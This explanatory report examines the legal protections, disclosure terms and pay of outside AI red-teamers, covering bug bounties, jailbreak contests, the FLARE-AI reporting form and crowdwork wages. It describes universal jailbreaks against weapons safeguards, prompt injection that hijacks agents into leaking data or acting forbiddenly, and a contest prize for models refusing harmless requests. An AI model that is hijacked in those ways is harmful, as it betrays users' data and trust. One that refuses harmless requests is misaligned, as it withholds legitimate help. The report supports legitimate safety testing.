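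The policy may not protect a tester who finds that a chatbot gives racist advice, because that may not be a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, but was still waiting for that guidance in January 2026. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue. A later administration could change the policy without passing a law.

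Researchers had also asked the US Copyright Office for a temporary exemption from section 1201's ban on bypassing technical protections, to allow research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Office considers such exemptions every three years. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, said it would back an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

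Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. She accepted that trustworthy AI was important, but thought the harm came from companies' control over their online platforms, not from section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. One of her officials, Suzy Wilson, said the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

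The refusal to grant a DMCA exemption was a limited setback. If the main obstacle is account bans, an exemption would not have removed it, and testers who only type prompts into their own accounts may have little to fear from section 1201 anyway. But the decision gives them no immunity, and a developer could still claim that they violated that section.

In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The exemption for ordinary security research should therefore last until October 2030. AI research has no exemption, so it would need a new one. The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the contested renewal, into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

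Recent European Union law has focused on the companies that receive reports. Longpre and colleagues point to the NIS 2 Directive, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up a process for coordinated disclosure, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires the same of software manufacturers. Both should give testers somewhere to send a report, but neither duty amounts to a promise not to prosecute the sender.

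### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it immediately. The finder reports the flaw privately to the developer, which confirms it and works on a fix. The finder publishes once the fix is out or an agreed period has passed, usually 90 days.

The deadline protects the finder as well as the public. Without one, a company could keep a report secret by never finishing the fix. Longpre and colleagues cite studies of ordinary software which found that disclosure by third parties greatly sped up the release of patches. Private reports alone do not always have that effect. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that told several companies about a flaw in their commercial language systems, got little response, and found that most of the companies had not fixed it at the time.

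"Publish after the fix" is harder to apply to a model than to a normal program. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, but retraining a model may only make a failure rarer. Outsiders often cannot see which version they are using, so they may be unable to check whether anything has changed. OpenAI has argued that model safety issues are not standalone bugs that it can fix directly. If that is right, a tester who promises to stay silent until the fix could never be free to publish, so a set publication date is much safer for the tester.

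Anthropic's terms leave some doubt about when researchers may publish. They bar researchers from telling the public or any third party about a vulnerability without notice, and CyberScoop's report mentions no deadline. But they also support researchers' right to publish, with Anthropic asking "only to coordinate on the timing". A tester who wants certainty should get a publication date in writing before sending the details.

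### OpenAI's biology bounty

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the tester promises to keep certain information secret, is stricter and may have no deadline. OpenAI uses one in its bounty for biological risks, which pays people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model past its safeguards on a whole set of test questions.

| Applications opened | System | Top prize | Challenge |
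|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | $25,000 | Ten questions |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 | Ten questions |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $25,000 | Five questions |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | $50,000 | A predefined biosafety challenge |

In the round that opened in July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered the main prize only for the first universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all the questions using several prompts. It kept the same prizes for GPT-5. By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped the $10,000 prize and offered only smaller, discretionary awards for partial success. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top prize and replaced the short contests with an ongoing private programme.

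Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. In the earlier rounds, the NDA covered prompts, outputs, findings and communications. The announcements give no end date for the secrecy, although the agreement may set one.

Because the confidentiality terms cover "communications", a tester apparently could not tell anyone if OpenAI rejected a result or took months to reply. The terms also cover "findings", so a specialist who spent weeks on the model and failed to get past its safeguards could not publish that, even though it would be useful evidence that the safeguards work. A tester who found a weakness and noticed that another company's model shared it could not easily warn that company.

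The conditions are at least clear in advance, and nobody has to apply. But the public and other developers also have an interest in the results, and they did not agree to the conditions.

### Secrecy and public warning

The case for secrecy is probably strongest in biology. A working jailbreak could help someone cause mass harm, and knowing the method does not help people protect themselves the way a warning about a leaked password would. The details of a universal jailbreak are useful mainly to the developer and to attackers. Publishing them after 90 days would be reckless if the method still worked, or worked on a competitor's model.

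Vetting has a similar justification. An open contest would invite thousands of people to practise getting dangerous answers, and the organiser could not know what they did with the answers.

Most arguments for secrecy concern the method used to defeat a safeguard. The public has good reasons to know that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was, and whether the company fixed it. Customers may want to switch to another product, and governments may want to ask questions. Outside experts also need to know about both safeguard failures and unsuccessful attacks to judge whether a company's safety claims are true. If an NDA covers all of this, only the company's own summary is available.

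Secrecy also hinders researchers. Longpre and colleagues warn that people who are unsure what they may publish tend to delay disclosure or share findings within a small circle, so others cannot reproduce the work. But in the FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues note that many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. They attribute this partly to confusing reporting channels.

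Even announcing a jailbreak without details helps attackers, because they learn that one exists and is worth looking for. A company could object for this reason, but the effect is probably small when the company is already advertising a $50,000 prize for a jailbreak.

For dangerous findings, a better agreement would require the tester to keep the method secret for as long as it works, but let them publish the flaw's existence and severity after a fixed period. It would also allow confidential warnings to other affected developers and to a public authority. Fairwork's newer principles for AI work already contain something close to this exception. For less dangerous flaws, such as a chatbot that gives worse advice to women, companies seem to need no more than ordinary coordinated disclosure.

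### One report for many companies

Longpre and colleagues designed a shared reporting form so that testers would not need a separate one for each company. They drew on their comparison of 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and three from bounty platforms. Some security researchers tried out prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

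The 12 systems differed in how far they let reporters protect themselves or speak publicly. Three accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the AI Incident Database, and the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies and researchers handle vulnerabilities. Anonymity is valuable to people who found a flaw by accident or are unsure whether their testing broke the terms of service, but it also makes them harder to pay or credit.

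Nine of the 12 reporting systems allowed public disclosure. The exceptions were OpenAI's form for reporting content and the systems run by MITRE, a US non-profit, and the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Eight of the 12 coordinated with other organisations. Only the forms from CERT and Google asked whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

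Among the experts, reporters asked for a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. The resulting form, FLARE-AI, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, so that the reporter does not send illegal images by mistake. The other answers determine which questions follow. The form has up to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory.

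Suppose Nadia thinks AI agents from four companies can leak her customers' details in the same way. With FLARE-AI, she could describe the problem once and name the products. It would suggest which developers, security agencies and incident databases to notify, and send the report to those she picks. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can import it directly into their own systems. She could also download it without giving her name and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on a server.

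The form saves her time, but it gives her no new permission. Each company still applies its own scope and publication rules. If Nadia has already promised one company to keep the flaw confidential, sending the report to the other three could break that promise, so she would do better to check the terms first or notify all four at once. She would also need a common publication date. If one company needs 30 days and another wants six months, publishing after 30 days could expose the second company's users.

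Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that collecting information about unfixed flaws could attract attackers, and that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw. This approach was informed by *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper that Longpre also led, on how third parties should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne cites the same paper among the recommendations to extend safe harbors to AI research. A form that accepts any flaw is risky to use if the company protects only people who report security bugs, and a broad safe harbor achieves less if the report never reaches the other companies with the same problem.

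## How bounties and prizes pay

Most bounty programmes and contests pay by result. A tester who spends a month looking for a flaw and finds none earns nothing. The advertised reward is therefore a poor guide to what the work pays per hour.

### Expected hourly earnings

A tester's expected earnings are what they would make on average if they did the same kind of search many times. For a bounty programme, the formula is:

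E = (p × R) ÷ H

The expected pay per hour is E = pR/H, where p is the chance that a search ends in a report that is valid, in scope and the first to describe the problem, R is the average reward for such a report, and H is the average number of hours per search, including searches that fail. A stricter version would subtract costs, such as a subscription to the product.

Suppose Nadia, the bookkeeper, searches for flaws in ten-hour stretches. (Every figure about her is an assumption.) One search in five turns up something to report, and she then needs another ten hours to repeat the test and write it up, so her average search takes 12 hours. Staff find 80% of her reports valid. Of the valid reports, 75% are in scope, and she is the first to report two-thirds of those. The organiser therefore pays for 40% of her reports, and p is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

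| Average reward | Nadia's expected pay per hour |
|---|---|
| $250 | $1.67 |
| $1,500 | $10 |
| $1,800 | $12 |
| $7,500 | $50 |

On average, there are more than 11 unpaid searches for every paid one. If Nadia wins $1,500 for a flaw that took her 20 hours to find and write up, she makes $75 an hour for that search, but $10 an hour when the unpaid searches are included.

Actual earnings also depend heavily on luck, which the average doesn't show. With an 8% chance per search, Nadia has a 43% chance of earning nothing in her first ten searches, which take about 120 hours. After 25 searches, or about 300 hours, the chance is still 12%. A higher reward doesn't shorten the wait, so someone who needs the money for rent may not be able to take part even when the average pay is good.

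Other testers also affect Nadia's earnings. If several equally fast testers would find the same flaw, each has an equal chance of being first, so doubling their number halves each one's expected pay. If an organiser doubles its rewards and attracts twice as many testers to each flaw, the average tester may be no better off. AI tools probably have a similar effect. They save Nadia time, but they also save time for her competitors and the developer's own engineers, who may find the flaw before she does.

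### What OpenAI's safety bounty accepts

The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 accepts three main kinds of problem:

- Risks from agents. An outsider's text might hijack a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, or an agent might perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. Reports of other harmful actions must show plausible and material harm.
- Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information related to its models' reasoning.
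- Weaknesses in account and platform integrity, such as ways to evade a ban or get past controls on automated use.

OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks, such as making a model use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may still reward a flaw outside the three categories if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and there are separate, practical steps to fix it.

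This preference for fixable problems goes back to OpenAI's first bounty in 2023. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company sent model safety issues to a separate form because investigating them took a lot of specialist research. That is a reasonable way to get problems fixed, but it means the hardest problems to fix, which may also be the most important to know about, earn the least.

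The programme seems to have paid very little at first. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates from the months in 2026 when OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 was open. By then OpenAI had rewarded six reports in the safety programme, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. SecurityWeek put the maximum at $7,500. In Nadia's example, the minimum works out to $1.67 an hour and the maximum to $50.

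The post offers three explanations. OpenAI's systems might already be robust, which the post's author thinks is most likely. Too few people might know about the programme, or OpenAI might be reading its own rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, because they cannot see which reports OpenAI rejected and why. If OpenAI published even a few rejected reports, as the post suggests, it would help contributors estimate p before they spend time on a search.

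The post also objects to the rule that a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time, since one success can do serious damage. This is a good objection for flaws that many people will encounter. If a million users' agents open a malicious document that makes them leak data 5% of the time, about 50,000 users will have their data leaked. Staff need to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, but they could ask for more trials instead of a higher success rate.

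### OpenAI's security rewards

OpenAI has paid for ordinary security flaws for longer, and pays much more for them. Its 2023 programme offered up to $20,000. Soon after it opened, Fortune (2023) found that testers had identified 14 flaws and the average payout was $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300. At least one large reward, of $6,500, had raised the average. The typical reward was therefore a better guide to what a new tester could expect than the average or the maximum.

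OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* raised the maximum reward to $100,000 in March 2025 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". The changes of November 2026 kept that limit on the base reward and mostly improved the rewards below it. Pogorelec reports that bonuses can bring the total for an exceptional finding to $172,000. Other critical flaws can earn up to $30,000 in core products such as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models.

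OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, runs a five-tier loyalty programme, and sets aside extra money for short campaigns on newly launched features. The multiplier seems fair because it pays testers for some of the hours they spend on a reliable demonstration, which saves the engineers time. The loyalty bonus is harder to justify to a newcomer, who can report the same flaw equally well and earn less.

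OpenAI topped up both base and loyalty awards from the previous 30 days. Testers rewarded before then got nothing extra, but topping up recent awards is still better than no top-up, and it removes a reason to delay a report when a tester expects rates to rise.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

The forum post also describes the rewards at Anthropic and Google. Their maximums are hard to compare with OpenAI's because each company pays for something different.

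| Programme | What earns the top reward | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | A severe, consistently reproducible flaw, with recommended fixes | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional critical vulnerability | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, biology (private) | A new universal jailbreak | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | A top-ranked flaw in a top-priority product | $20,000 |

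Google ranks flaws by type, with harmful actions by an AI system and leaks of sensitive data at the top. It then adjusts the reward for the importance of the product, so a flaw in Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant. It pays nothing for jailbreaks or hallucinations. Testers can at least see in advance which flaws pay most.

Anthropic raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, and later to $35,000. A higher reward need not mean better pay per hour, because Anthropic was also improving its safeguards during this period, and finding a universal jailbreak may now take much longer. Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's biology bounty both require relevant experience and a non-disclosure agreement.

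In Microsoft's ranked contest LLMail-Inject, teams tried to get past successive levels of defences against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that the runners-up were five people from the security company Trend Micro. They had built systems to detect such attacks, and felt that this gave them a significant advantage early on. An amateur in the contest had to learn in unpaid time what the Trend Micro team had learned at work.

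### The agent challenge of 2025

Much better figures exist for a contest that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan is an AI security company in Pittsburgh whose Arena website lets people compete to make models break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was the main sponsor, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers.

Entrants tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 simulated situations, without knowing which of 22 models they were testing. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan calls a successful attempt a "break".

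The prize pool was $171,800. The rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided it like this:

| Prize | Amount | Who could win |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings by number of breaks | $86,000 | The top 40 to 60 in each of the first three weekly waves, and the top 100 overall |
| Shares per break | $45,000 | Anyone with a counted break, in proportion to their number |
| First to break a model | $25,800 | The first person to achieve every target behaviour in a wave on one model, at $300 a time |
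| Harmless requests refused | $10,000 | The 20 people who found the most, at $500 each |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new users to succeed, at $100 each |

The $45,000 worked like a bounty with a variable price. Gray Swan split each $15,000 pool among the breaks, counting only the first 15,000, so each counted break would have been worth $5 if there were 3,000 and $1 if the limit was reached. Entrants could not know what a break would be worth when they made it, because every success by someone else lowered its value.

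The $300 prizes were closer to winner-take-all. In a wave with nine target behaviours, someone who was first on eight won nothing from this part of the pool. Gray Swan also used speed to rank the top five entrants, who all finished with 924 breaks. Their overall ranking prizes ranged from $2,000 for first place to $1,000 for fifth.

Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people won money. The five top-ranked entrants received about $32,900 in total across all prize types, or 19% of the pool. The top ten received 31%, and the other 151 winners averaged about $780 each. The fourth-placed entrant earned the most, $9,262.44, probably by doing well in the other prize categories.

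The agent challenge spread its prize money fairly widely for a contest. Nobody received more than about 5% of the pool, whereas Twitter gave half of its bias bounty money to a single entry. Still, about 92% of entrants in the agent challenge received no cash prize. Some of them may have earned a few dollars that they could not yet collect, because Gray Swan paid only people who had earned at least $100 and carried smaller sums over to future competitions. The $100 newcomer prize was just enough to reach this threshold.

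Nobody published how many hours entrants worked, but the number of attempts allows a rough estimate. The average entrant made about 900 attempts and received about $86. The rules banned automation, so people had to write each attempt by hand. Assuming each attempt took a minute on average, the average entrant worked 15 hours and made $5.73 an hour. At two minutes per attempt, the rate falls to $2.86. The highest earner would have made about $58 an hour if they worked 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

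A top-ten place also came with fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. To someone who wanted to work in the field, the interviews might have been worth more than the $500 prize for tenth place.

### Bigger prizes and harder targets

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far. The $300,000 in prizes came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios appeared every week until 2 November, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

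The pool was about 75% larger than in 2025, but the work had become harder. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that skilled entrants in the first Arena contest, in 2024, could usually get past even the best-protected models within about a day. The best performer then was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for it. Models have since become more robust, and setting up a test of an agent takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. If the same number of people now needed twice as many hours each, they would earn about 13% less per hour despite the larger pool.

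Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* reports that Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, made $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. He would have made about $20 an hour if each challenge took half an hour, and about $5 an hour if each took two hours. Forbes remarks that his earnings are not a lot for a well-paid software engineer, and Bettridge says he started because he enjoyed seeing models fail.

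He also did much better than most. By October 2025, Gray Swan had paid out more than $350,000 and had over 6,600 community members, or about $53 per member. Its weekly practice challenges offered no prize money then. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* presents the challenges as preparation for paid contests and a way to build a record that leads to paid security work. Practice hours like these belong in H, though few people would think to count them.

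### 3,000 hours on Anthropic's safeguards

One Anthropic bounty tested constitutional classifiers, a safeguard meant to stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers had to use a universal jailbreak to get a protected model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic estimates in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months, an average of at least 16 hours each.

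The Decoder (2025) reported that nobody succeeded, although $15,000 was on offer. If one person had won the full amount, it would have come to at most $5 for each hour the group worked, and the other participants would have received nothing from it.

The failed attempts were valuable to Anthropic because a safeguard that withstands thousands of hours of skilled effort is more trustworthy than an untested one, and the company cited the result as evidence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version blocked 95% of attacks that would otherwise have worked. The bounty tested a separate question, whether a determined person could find one method that worked almost every time.

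Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a nearly universal one. The other two needed several separate jailbreaks.

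Anthropic spent about 18 cents per interaction. If each interaction took one minute, participants averaged about $11 an hour, but only the four winning teams received any money. Under the same assumption, average pay was higher than in the agent challenge, but each participant was much less likely to be paid.

In the public round, outsiders found a universal way through a safeguard of the same kind as one that had survived 3,000 hours of testing in the first round. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because the first tested a prototype with ten questions and the second had eight levels. Even so, when testers report no success, they have shown that a flaw is hard to find, and organisers should not present their work as proof that there isn't one.

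### Comparing ways to pay

| Design | What it rewards | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Evidence that a system held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all prize | Being the best or the first | Every entrant | Survives if the organiser records all attempts |
| Bounty per finding | Each new, valid flaw | The tester | Usually lost, since testers rarely report a failed search |
| Payment for taking part | Time or completed tests | The organiser | Can be part of the paid work |
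| Hybrid | Effort, with extra for success | Both sides | Can be part of the paid work |

A winner-take-all prize suits a goal that somebody only needs to reach once, such as showing that a universal jailbreak exists. It is a bad way to collect many different flaws, because an entrant with a modest finding has no reason to write it up. It also favours speed, which Gray Swan tried to avoid at a small DEF CON contest by having judges award four $250 prizes to the most interesting attacks (described in its *DEF CON 33*).

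Bounties pay for modest findings too, so they suit a product that is already in use and has many separate faults. The organiser learns very little from them about its successes, because a month without reports could mean that 500 experts tried and failed or that nobody tried.

Records of failed attempts solve this problem. If 300 independent attempts of the same kind all fail, a simple statistical rule puts the true success rate below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, with about 95% confidence. Real testers learn from one another and change their methods, so the rule is only a rough guide. Even this estimate requires knowing the number of attempts.

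Gray Swan's platform recorded every attempt, so the company could report that people broke the most robust model in 1.47% of chats and the least robust in 6.49%. More than 96% of the attempts behind these rates failed and earned no prize money. The US standards agency NIST calls such competitions a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under pressure. If that assessment is a large part of what sponsors want, the people who made those failed attempts have supplied much of it.

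The $10,000 for refusals of harmless requests was a good addition for a related reason. A developer could do well in an attack contest by making its model refuse almost everything, and paying people to find needless refusals reveals when this has happened.

Paying contributors for taking part moves the risk of an unsuccessful search to the organiser. Suppose the organiser pays Nadia $12 an hour and no reward. Her searches take an average of 12 hours and 8% of them succeed, so each valid finding costs the organiser $1,800, the same as the bounty that would earn her an average of $12 an hour. A $1,500 bounty would save the organiser $300 per finding but reduce Nadia's average pay to $10 an hour.

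In a hybrid, the organiser might pay her $12 an hour and $500 for each accepted report. Her expected pay would be $12 + (0.08 × $500) ÷ 12, or $15.33 an hour. She would have a reason to keep looking for serious flaws, and she could still pay her rent in a month when she found none.

### The organiser's case for paying only for results

An organiser usually can't see how skilled its testers are or how hard they work. Nadia succeeds in 8% of her searches, but someone else might succeed in 1% and spend ten hours on each search. At $12 an hour, each finding from that person would cost $12,000 on average. A bounty costs the same whoever finds the flaw, so the organiser can let everyone try without interviewing them first. Without open entry, the lawyer from Melbourne might never have had the chance to show their ability.

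Fraud is another concern. People can use AI tools to produce plausible reports with almost no effort, and even a programme that paid only for valid findings could attract too many such reports, as Hale described at GitHub. An organiser that paid for every report, or for hours it could not check, would attract many more.

The agent challenge paid about $2.77 per successful break. If each attempt took one minute, its entrants worked 30,000 hours in total, and paying them $12 an hour would have cost $360,000, more than twice the prize pool. At that cost, the sponsors might have admitted only a few hundred people.

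These are good reasons for an open bounty to pay only for results. They apply much less to private programmes, where the organiser has already checked each tester's experience and admitted a limited number. The organiser can also track their work. Anthropic estimated that testers spent 3,000 hours on its own bounty, which would have cost about $90,000 at $30 an hour.

Testers also risk more in a private programme, because a non-disclosure agreement can leave them with nothing to publish after an unpaid search. An organiser that wants evidence that its safeguard works should pay testers a basic fee for an agreed number of hours and a record of what they tried, and reserve the large reward for a success. In an open contest, where paying everyone a fee would be too expensive, the organiser could at least publish the number of entrants, the share who won anything and the typical hours worked,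 so that future entrants can estimate their chances.

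## Hourly and per-task pay, and the legal status of testers

Developers also pay for testing by the hour or the task, usually through another company. A company that pays by the hour wants to check how testers spend their time. The more closely it supervises them, the more they resemble employees, who have legal rights that bounty reporters usually lack.

### From crowdworkers to expert networks

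Gillespie and colleagues describe a red-teaming study, published by Anthropic in 2022, in which researchers enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The crowdworkers also judged whether the chatbot's responses were harmful. Untrained people would probably find fewer flaws in today's more robust models.

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI sought help from more than 50 experts, mainly in cybersecurity and in "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse of online services. Gillespie and colleagues see developers moving red-teaming to outside vendors, often overseas, which makes the workers harder to trace and protect. Mary Gray, who co-wrote the paper, had described similar problems in *Ghost Work*, her 2019 book with Siddharth Suri. The title refers to the paid tasks people do behind software that looks automatic. Gray and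 Suri argue that platforms leave workers to bear the cost of finding tasks and learning how to do them.

More than 900,000 freelancers use Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Outlier's clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google. Mercor, a competitor that specialises in professionals, says about 30,000 of them work through it each week.

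Most of this work produces training data, but some of it is very close to testing. Workers write difficult questions, specify what a good answer must contain, and rate a chatbot's answers. Their pay is therefore a reasonable guide to what a hired tester might earn.

Pay varies enormously. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do this work outside their full-time jobs. These groups have very different bargaining power, since a radiologist can turn down a bad offer more easily than someone who has just lost their job.

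凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) includes the story of a writer under the pseudonym Katya. An advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor. After an interview with an AI, she signed a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

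Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good. But the project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes later, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Her hourly rate meant that she would be paid even if a search was unsuccessful, but it didn't guarantee that she would have work.

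Unpaid hours also push a tester's actual hourly pay below the advertised rate. Suppose Nadia, the bookkeeper, does 20 hours of paid testing at $45 an hour, but also spends four unpaid hours in training and six waiting for tasks. She makes $900 in 30 hours, or $30 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes both problems.

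Time limits can have a similar effect. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused pay for work that ran past a set time limit. If Nadia is paid $30 an hour for at most one hour per task, and a task takes her 90 minutes, she makes $20 an hour. The limit turns her hourly wage into a price per task. Such limits are especially unsuitable for safety testing, because a tester who stops to investigate something odd loses money.

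### Unpaid time on Mechanical Turk

The most detailed measurements of unpaid time come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks for anyone who qualifies. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) uses records from a browser plugin that workers chose to install. The plugin logged each task's reward, when the worker accepted the task, and when they submitted it or returned it unfinished. The records cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017.

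The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how working time is measured. The lowest figure comes from adding up the time between accepting and finishing each task, which counts some minutes twice when a worker holds several tasks at once. Correcting for this gives the higher figures. Only about 4% of workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

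Hara and colleagues then measured how much time went unpaid:

| Unpaid time | Hours recorded | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks returned unfinished | 45,778, or 32% of all time on tasks | The reason for returning them |
| Gaps between tasks | 4,603 | Gaps longer than a minute |
| Rejected tasks | 240, or 0.7% of time on tasks with a known outcome | About 70% of tasks, whose outcome the plugin did not record |

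Leaving returned tasks out of the calculation would raise the workers' combined hourly earnings by about 47%, but this figure probably overstates the effect of those tasks. Half of them lasted less than 29 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a small number of very long ones make up much of the total time. Some workers may have left a task open while they did something else. On the other hand, the study missed any search for work that took longer than a minute.

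Workers lost little time to rejection, but they had good reason to fear it, because a low approval rate can shut them out of later tasks. Some may have returned tasks to avoid rejection.

Most clients paid more than $2 an hour, and the average client paid $11.58, but a fairly small number posted huge quantities of low-paying tasks, including one that posted more than 405,000. Pay also varied widely by type of work. The median was $1.26 an hour for tasks that mostly involved transcribing or describing material, and $8.94 for tasks such as rating articles, images and products.

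The wage of $2 an hour is probably a poor guide to pay for skilled AI testing. The figures are about ten years old, and the median submitted task took 41 seconds, while a serious test of an agent can take hours. Judging material, which is closer to safety testing than transcription is, paid about seven times as much as transcription. The rejection rate does not apply to bounties, because bounty programmes reject many honest reports as duplicates or out of scope.

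The finding about unpaid time is more likely to carry over, because workers on much newer platforms also complain about it. Fairwork's low score for the data company Appen suggests that terms have stayed poor even as the work has moved on from 41-second tasks.

Hara and colleagues also found that tasks requiring a qualification barely paid more than those that didn't, with a median of $2.63 an hour against $2.45. But the most common requirement was a record of approved work, not a professional skill. A general tester who spends hours on a platform's entrance tests may therefore earn little more by passing them, but the finding probably doesn't apply to a doctor whose knowledge is scarce.

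### Who counts as an employee

Under California law, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and reimbursement of business expenses. Independent contractors have to negotiate for all of these. Many AI companies and data vendors are based in California, and the state uses a strict test of who is a contractor, known as the ABC test. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by a law firm that represents employees, explains that a worker is presumed to be an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

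- A: the worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

US federal wage law uses a looser test. Workers are employees if the relationship as a whole shows that they depend economically on the company, and contractors if they are really in business for themselves. No single factor is decisive, so the same tester could be an employee under state law and a contractor under federal law.

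Applying the ABC test to AI testing gives roughly these results:

| Part of the test | Tester hired through a data platform | Bounty reporter |
|---|---|---|
| A: free from control | Doubtful if the platform sets the method and records the screen | Usually, since reporters choose their hours and methods within the scope |
| B: outside the usual business | Doubtful if the platform sells testing or data | Open to argument, since testing is part of making a model |
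| C: runs a similar business | Only if the tester has other clients | Likely for a professional researcher, doubtful for an amateur |

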